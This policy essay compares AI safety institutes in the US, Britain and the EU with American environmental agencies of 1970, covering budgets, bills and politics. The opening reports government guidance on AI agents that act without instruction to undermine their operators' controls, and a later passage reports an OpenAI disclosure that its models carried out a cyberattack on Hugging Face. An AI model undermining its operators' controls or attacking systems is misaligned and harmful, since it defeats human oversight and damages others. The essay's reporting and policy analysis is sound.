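In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the guidance covers agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, a company should confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work, and should notify the government. CAISI drew on its experience of testing models, and an industry consortium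 commented on the text.

The center also works with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes their first joint product, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models on it. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

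The center's output has therefore shrunk but not stopped. CAISI still offers companies guidance on responding to incidents, but it no longer tells the public how a particular company's new model performed in its tests.

### Money and staff

Three comparisons with the British institute appeared in 2026:

| Source | British funding | British staff |
|---|---|---|
| A software trade association, February | 10 times the American | 10 times the American |
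| Transformer, July | Almost 6 times | More than 3 times |
| ABC News, November | About 8 times | Not given |

The last two differ mainly in what they count as the American budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants more money for the center, adds half the loan to the appropriation and gets $15 million for the year, the figure Transformer used. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation, which is reasonable for November, since the loan covered a period that ended on 30 September.

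The British figure is £66 million per financial year, according to the AI Security Institute. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. Since 8.8 is closer to nine than eight, the Associated Press may have used an older British budget or a different exchange rate. The trade association's tenfold figure for money looks like the same comparison rounded up. Its staff figure is harder to reconcile with Transformer's. The center may have hired people between February and July, or the two counts may have included different kinds of staff.

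The American center has more tasks than when it started, but its annual appropriation is no larger than the original $10 million. IFP estimated that the work assigned to the center in the administration's July 2025 AI plan would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP calculates that the center would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does.

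### The British institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer work on freedom of speech or bias, which had been one of its original subjects. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office, the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's new partners. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

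The institute is still a directorate of the science and technology department, with no statutory basis and no power over companies, but it has outlasted the Conservative government that founded it. A former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a public letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham.

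The British institute's output is easier to see than the American center's. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from the American center. The institute has also published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. In its tests of hacking ability, the best freely downloadable models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025.

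Influence inside government explains some of the difference between the two bodies. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Transformer reports that the institute's findings inform the work of British regulators, who have powers it lacks.

Its weakness became visible in September 2026. According to press reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review had finished. The institute said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers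 never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the future but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Before the October budget, the government responded by promising the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the period the money covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by £30 million, or about 45 percent. If it all came in one year, the budget would nearly triple.

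Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". More money would let the government's institute test more models, but companies and Washington would still decide which ones.

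### Attempts to give the American center a statute

The bill that has advanced furthest is Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The version dated 16 June, in the committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. The center's director would have to evaluate American and foreign models, but developers could still refuse to take part.

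The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but an authorization only permits Congress to provide money in a separate spending law. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in a discussion draft he had released with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported raising the amount later.

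Most of the arguments for a statute concern stability. The center's duties appear in press releases and White House plans, which an administration can change in a day. Supporters think a statute would protect the center from political pressure and make it easier to recruit people who now earn far more in industry. The bill would have helped with some of the events of 2025 and 2026, though not with all of them:

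| What happened | Would the bill have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Trump revoked the founding order | Yes. The center would have rested on an act of Congress. |
| The administration changed the name twice | Probably. The bill fixes a name, and the order on "super intelligence" did not cover statutes. |
| The White House removed a director after four days | No. The Commerce Department would choose the director, who would have no fixed term. |
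| The administration stopped the reports on models | Probably not. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not. |
| Other officials decided the export controls | Partly. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy. |
| Funding stayed near its first level | Partly. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. |

The bill would also give the center no regulatory power, and the law would expire five years after enactment. Nobody could publish information that a company had shared with the center unless the company agreed, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would probably persuade more companies to cooperate, but a regulator who learned of a danger through the center's tests might have to prove it again from other evidence.

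Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced a broader Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in early 2026. It would authorize the center and create shared test facilities, public datasets and prize challenges. *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Young, 2026) lists endorsements from software companies' lobbyists and from groups that campaign for AI safety.

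Neither bill seems to have passed by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in mid-September. By then, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, and he hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. The committee vote was unanimous, so opposition to the center itself does not explain the delay. The discussion draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, which most Democrats opposed, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

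The next Congress will be more interested in AI. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Several members want binding rules for companies, which go well beyond a statute for the center:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Trahan is now rewriting it, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.
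- The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would add civil penalties and emergency powers, and states could adopt stronger protections.

Trump opposes binding rules and could veto either one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to pass, but not, for now, the 67 needed to override a veto. He suggests putting popular measures into bills that the government cannot do without. A short clause authorizing the center would fit that approach better than a system of regulation.

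### Closeness to the White House

The administration's own answer to the center's lack of influence is to bring it closer to the President. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need for this. Supporters add that the center might gain prominence and perhaps funding. Their best evidence is the export controls, because the center did the tests but people closer to the President made the decision.

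Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or withhold the center's findings to please the technology industry. The center would also be easier to influence if its officials reported to the White House informally, since no law or published rule would show who could instruct them.

The British institute continues to publish while its chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister, so closeness to political leaders does not have to stop a testing body from publishing. The American record is less encouraging. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, and the ban on publishing model reports followed in June. The timing does not show that either man was responsible, but the center had more White House supervision from the spring on and ended the year with less visible output.

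The two proposals are also compatible, since a statute could require publication and still let the President's staff receive the findings first. The present bill does not do this, though changing "may" to "shall" in its publication clause would bring it much closer. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, is considering how to check companies' safety claims independently. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, mentioned private auditors in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the government relies on private auditors, CAISSI could end up supervising them or competing with them for work.

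### Japan, South Korea and Canada

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI. The law relies on cooperation and imposes no fines, so the Japanese institute still works through guidance and joint tests.

South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The act permits the country's AI safety institute but does not require it, so the science minister could still close it.

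Canada's institute, also abbreviated CAISI, still has no statute. A bill that would have regulated high-risk AI systems died in January 2025 when the Prime Minister suspended Parliament.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The duties of companies that make general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Enforcement can go through four steps:

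1. The office asks the company for documents and information about a model.
2. If the answers are not enough, or independent scientists warn of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code.
3. The Commission can ask the company to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
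4. It can fine the company for breaking the rules, and also for withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a measure from the third step.

These powers have gaps. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, and a company that keeps a model off the European market has very few obligations to the office. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use its powers, since a contested case could easily take years.

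Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to meet the duties. Companies that signed can expect the office to check them against it. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

### The renamed network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. By then the American and British governments had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The members continue to run joint tests, and an exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The network has no treaty and no authority over its members, so it can test only the models that members or companies make available.

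## The environmental institutions and the AI safety institutes compared

The table compares the three American institutions of 1970 with the American center that tests AI models (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026), the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The rows on supporters, companies and parties describe the older three when they were created and the newer three in late 2026.

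| | NEPA | EPA | Clean Air Act amendments | American center | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Reorganization plan, ratified by Congress in 1984 | Statute | Commerce Department decision | Decision by ministers | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Binding duties | Agencies must write impact statements | Many, all from separate statutes | Standards and plans by fixed dates | None | None | Supervision of companies under the AI Act |
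| Who can sue | People a project harms, within the limits of 2026 | Companies, states and others affected by its decisions | Any person, after giving notice | Nobody, over a failure to test or publish | Nobody, in practice | Companies can contest its decisions; outsiders can rarely force it to act |
| Inherited staff and money | Almost none | More than 5,600 staff, $1.4 billion | About 1,000 federal air pollution staff | Hardly any; started with about a dozen staff and $10 million | The taskforce's researchers and £100 million | Some Commission staff, €46.5 million |
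| Organized supporters | Environmental groups, local opponents of projects | State agencies, cities with sewage grants, environmental groups | Environmental and health groups, state agencies | AI safety groups, software trade associations | AI safety researchers, some regulators | Digital rights and consumer groups |
| Companies' interest in one national rule | Low | Some | High among carmakers | High, but for a law that overrides the states | Low, since Britain has no state AI laws | High, since one act covers 27 countries |
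| Party competition | Low between parties, high between two Democratic senators | Some | High, between Nixon and Muskie | Low over the center, growing over AI | Low | Low |

The last three rows are judgments, and the EU column is the least certain because the office has had its enforcement powers only since August.

### Duties, money and supporters

The old institutions differ from the new ones more clearly in their duties and exposure to lawsuits than in their legal basis, since the EPA began without a founding statute and the EU office has one. Anyone who thinks the EPA has missed a Clean Air Act deadline can take it to court, but no law requires the American center to test models, so nobody can sue it for failing to test one. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to the center.

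NEPA's record suggests that even a weak right to sue can matter. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, points out that environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided. They won in the lower courts, which could cancel an approval but could not order an agency to do less harm. In a 1989 decision quoted in *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), the Supreme Court said NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". This limited right still changed how agencies planned projects for fifty years. But such a right can also shrink. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, called the changes of 2025 the start of NEPA's most consequential retrenchment, and the December 2026 act went further.

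Excluding sewage grants, the EPA of 1970 had about $200 million, or roughly $1.7 billion at today's prices. The American center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center could use more money because the people it needs can easily earn higher salaries in industry.

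If the earlier finding is right that institutions last when outside groups depend on them, the row on supporters matters most. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists the Software & Information Industry Association, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the backers of a bill to authorize the center. But endorsing a bill takes little effort. If the center closed tomorrow, AI companies would lose some free testing by specialists in hacking and weapons, but no state agency or business plan would be much affected. The EU office is in a stronger position, since a company that has paid to comply with the AI Act has a reason to want its competitors supervised too.

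Building wider support may be difficult. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that most people who want AI regulated are not moved mainly by arguments about losing control of it, so a mass movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality and the environment. In polls from the autumn of 2026, people rated keeping AI under human control about as important as protecting workers, which only partly supports his claim. His point about organizing is stronger. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly suggests that a small technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. The AI institutes had a summit of officials and executives rather than local events like Earth Day's 12,000, whose organizers went on to found lobbying groups and ecology centers.

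Some campaigners would also hesitate to defend a body that depends on AI companies' cooperation. Felix de Simone began his career in environmental policy and is now an organizer at PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most powerful models. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigning had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry".

### Was the window of 2023 wasted?

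The case against the founders of the institutes is that they used a rare moment of political attention in 2023 to make announcements. No law protected the new bodies or gave them duties. When governments changed, new officials could rename them, dismiss a director and stop a series of reports without a vote. Congress used a similar moment in 1970 to write duties and deadlines into law.

This describes the American institute accurately, but it is less clear whether anything better was available in 2023. In 1971, a quarter of Americans named pollution, unprompted, as a major national problem, while hardly anyone named AI in late 2023. So members of Congress had little to gain from a strict law that few voters were asking for.

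By 1970, Muskie's subcommittee had held years of hearings, and HEW had been studying air pollution since the 1950s. The British government had no comparable proposal ready for regulating advanced AI in 2023. Its position was that it had to understand the technology before it could regulate it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. When ChatGPT drew attention to AI, lawmakers could add rules on general-purpose models to a bill that was already well advanced. This fits Kingdon's theory, which predicts that a policy window gives an advantage to people who already have a proposal.

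The founders of the American institute can more fairly be criticized for not securing a statute before the next President arrived. An executive decision was a reasonable way to start in November 2023, but the institute then needed a basis in law. A Senate committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. The EPA's supporters avoided this mistake. The agency opened on weak legal ground in December 1970, but within two years Congress had given it the Clean Air Act amendments and the Clean Water Act to administer.

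A statute would not have fully protected the center. A duty to publish evaluations would have given outsiders grounds to challenge the June 2026 ban on reports, but the bill now before the House provides only that the director "may" publish them. The EPA lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025 while all its legal duties remained in force, so even under a well-drafted law the center might have been required to publish evaluations without enough staff to do the testing.

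### What defenders of the institutes can reply

The founders meant the institutes to measure, and both governments said from the start that the institutes were not regulators. NIST, which houses the American center, has worked on measurement since 1901 without needing power over industry. Kratsios wants the center to keep to that tradition. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he supports establishing it in law but thinks it should concentrate on standards.

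The problem with this reply is that NIST can buy a steel bar and test it, but the center cannot buy a model that a company has not released. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena evidence but cannot order an airline to change anything. A similar subpoena power would let the center examine models without companies' permission and without making it a regulator.

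A government also has good reason to measure before it makes rules. In Asterisk's *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism*, Alec Stapp and Brian Potter of the Institute for Progress argue that the great environmental successes, such as removing lead from gasoline and reducing acid rain, came from laws that limited pollution directly. They think procedural laws like NEPA did much less good and now obstruct clean energy. Their essay does not discuss AI, but by the same distinction, a duty to write a safety report before releasing a model would resemble NEPA, while a limit on what the model may do would resemble the Clean Air Act.

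Regulators could limit lead in gasoline because they could measure it in grams per gallon. There is no agreed unit for how much an AI model helps a hacker, and the institutes' tests are an early attempt to find one. On this view, the institutes were right to work on measurement first, and their only weakness is that nobody has to act on the results.

An advisory or research body is probably a fairer comparison for the institutes than the EPA, as other defenders might say, but it does not make them look much better. The closest American example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995 because few people outside Congress depended on its reports.

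Three years is too short to judge whether a body will last, since most would survive that long even at a high yearly risk of being abolished. If Carpenter and Lewis are right that this risk peaks for American agencies between five and twelve years, the American center is only now approaching the dangerous period. It is more useful to compare how the bodies changed in their early years than how long they have lasted. The EPA had gained several new laws to enforce by its third anniversary in 1973, whereas the American center had stopped publishing its reports on models by its third anniversary.

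A statute matters less to the survival of a British body than to that of an American one, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law as well as close an office. The British institute has no statute, but it has outlasted the government that founded it, and its budget has grown. A statute could still help it by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. The institute had no such condition to rely on when its access to American models was in doubt in September 2026.

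The EPA is a poor precedent for a body without legal duties. It inherited the laws that its programs already administered, and either house of Congress could have rejected the plan that created it. The American center inherited no laws to enforce, and Congress has never voted on whether it should exist.

### Where the two cases differ in kind

In 1970 most Americans told pollsters that air pollution in their own area was serious, and they could often see or smell it. The dangers the AI safety institutes study are mostly in the future, although less so than in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools, but an attack like this does not damage people's surroundings as pollution does.

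Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to a smokestack. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that seven in ten Americans oppose having one built locally, and that 48 percent of all Americans strongly oppose it. The opposition crosses party lines, but it has little to do with the institutes, which test models and have no authority over construction. Congress could satisfy most opponents with a law on electricity bills and zoning, without changing how models are tested.

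In 1970, Congress could order a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons five years ahead because car exhaust would still contain the same gases in 1975. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and the abilities that worry governments change with them. Rulemaking is much slower. Stapp and Potter note that the EPA took eleven years to write rules for 65 toxic water pollutants, and by then industry had introduced new chemicals. A detailed AI statute could become outdated before it took effect, so a law that requires companies to test, report and correct faults would probably stay useful longer than one that sets a specific limit.

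The institutes also had almost nothing to build on. The EPA could issue air quality standards within five months because HEW had spent years preparing the evidence. In this respect the AI institutes resemble the federal air program of 1955, which also imposed no standards and took fifteen years to become part of a regulator. That program's budget of $5 million a year, about $60 million in today's money, was six times the American center's appropriation. The Public Health Service, which ran the program, avoided enforcement to keep on good terms with the states, and the institutes have a similar reason not to upset AI companies.

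The last difference is how far national rules can reach. A country can clean up much of its own air, and foreign carmakers had to meet the American limits to sell to American customers. The EU office also relies on access to its market, but a company can withhold a model from one market, and people anywhere can copy a model that its developer has released for download. President Trump also argues that slowing down would let China take the lead. A national standard countered steelmakers' threats in 1970 to move production to another state, but no equivalent law covers both the United States and China.

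### Writers who have made the comparison

Most writers who draw on environmental history for AI look to climate change or plastics, and few discuss the agencies of 1970. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that AI and climate change have the same structure: drought, heat waves and rising seas all come from greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and job losses, deepfakes and the worst scenarios all come from growing AI capabilities. The parallel helps explain why many separate harms might need one policy, but it is a weaker guide to writing that policy, because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere and AI capability is not a single substance that inspectors can measure.

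Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI to synthetic plastics, which spread through daily life until nobody could avoid them. Governments have tried to limit the damage while production keeps rising. The comparison is a reason to regulate AI early, since people who depend on a product will resist strict rules on it. That argument fits the record of 1970 less well, because Congress regulated cars even though Americans depended heavily on them.

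A climate campaigner who took up AI safety in 2026 found many of its debates familiar, but warned in *Notes from the other existential risk* that some AI risks may develop much faster than climate change, leaving less time to learn from mistakes. This difference in speed is the strongest objection to any comparison that treats the slow growth of pollution law between 1955 and 1970 as reassuring.

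### Public attention in 2026

Concern about AI in the autumn of 2026 was at least as widespread as concern about pollution in 1970. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 percent wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an October poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly.

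AI was a less salient public issue than pollution had been. Pollution rose from ninth of ten issues to second between 1965 and 1970. AI ranked eleventh of fifteen in the Morning Consult poll of October 2023 and eleventh of sixteen in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), which reported that 44 percent of registered voters called it very important to their vote. The questions differ, but AI does not seem to have climbed much relative to other issues.

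Events have nonetheless brought AI back to Congress. That summer, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that lawmaking follows a pattern of "punctuated equilibria", with long lulls and short bursts. He thought that "some scary thing" might suddenly create interest in strengthening the center. The Hugging Face attack came to light soon afterwards. In September, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Semafor's sources said that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely prompted the bill. By early December no such bill had passed.

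If this is a second window, it differs from the first because proposals are ready. The House bill on the American center has a finished text and a unanimous committee vote. Other drafts would require safety plans, incident reports and audits. But opponents are also prepared, since AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on lobbying and elections. In 1970, according to *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*, business was too poorly organized to lobby well and mobilized only after the new laws had passed.

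### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

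Carmakers made voluntary promises in the 1960s too. When Muskie became convinced that they had lied about their progress, he stopped trusting any arrangement that let them set the pace. A company that breaks the accord could cause the same loss of trust, but only if someone outside the company can detect the breach. That depends on the auditors, whom AI companies now choose themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. It argues for private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made government agencies less independent of the President.

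States have gone beyond pledges. Illinois and California have adopted laws on audits of AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federation also counts Connecticut among the states that have helped make evaluation a core part of AI policy. State laws bind companies that do business in the state, but states have no intelligence services or national laboratories to help them check models.

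The year 2026 looks most like the 1960s in companies' interest in a single national rule. Carmakers accepted federal limits because they feared a different standard in every state. In June, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the draft Great American AI Act by warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of advanced models for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but states could still have regulated models in use.

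The case for overriding state laws depends on what Congress requires of companies in return. In 1965 carmakers got one standard and had to meet it. Under the June draft, large developers would have had to report serious incidents and hire a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's advice. Such a bargain can fail. After Congress stopped funding the EPA's noise office, federal noise limits continued to block state ones. If Congress overrode state AI laws and then neglected the federal testing center, companies could end up with neither state nor federal supervision. The draft's three-year limit would have reduced that risk.

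### Rivalry between the parties

The conditions for a contest like the one between Nixon and Muskie exist in 2026. Majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and few Americans think either party handles the issue better. Sixty-seven percent disapprove of Trump's performance on AI.

No contest of that kind has started. Trump has built his position on opposing limits, and he cannot run for another term, so he has less reason than Nixon had to outdo a likely challenger. The accord may have been a modest bid for credit five weeks before the midterm elections, but it was not an attempt to be stricter than the Democrats. The Democrats are competing more with each other. In October a House Democrat proposed letting people harmed by AI sue developers for damages, on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for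 catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House proposal differs from a citizen suit, which can force an agency to do its job.

AI safety may divide the parties before either tries to win voters on it. In the Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters called AI very important, a gap of 20 points. The gap is now 51 points on environment and climate policy, which had bipartisan sponsors in 1970. A Republican who wants to lead on AI safety still has many supporters in his own party, since about half of Republicans think the technology is moving too fast. With Trump in office until January 2029, the most likely rivals on the issue are the people who hope to succeed him, and none of them has yet made AI safety a signature issue.
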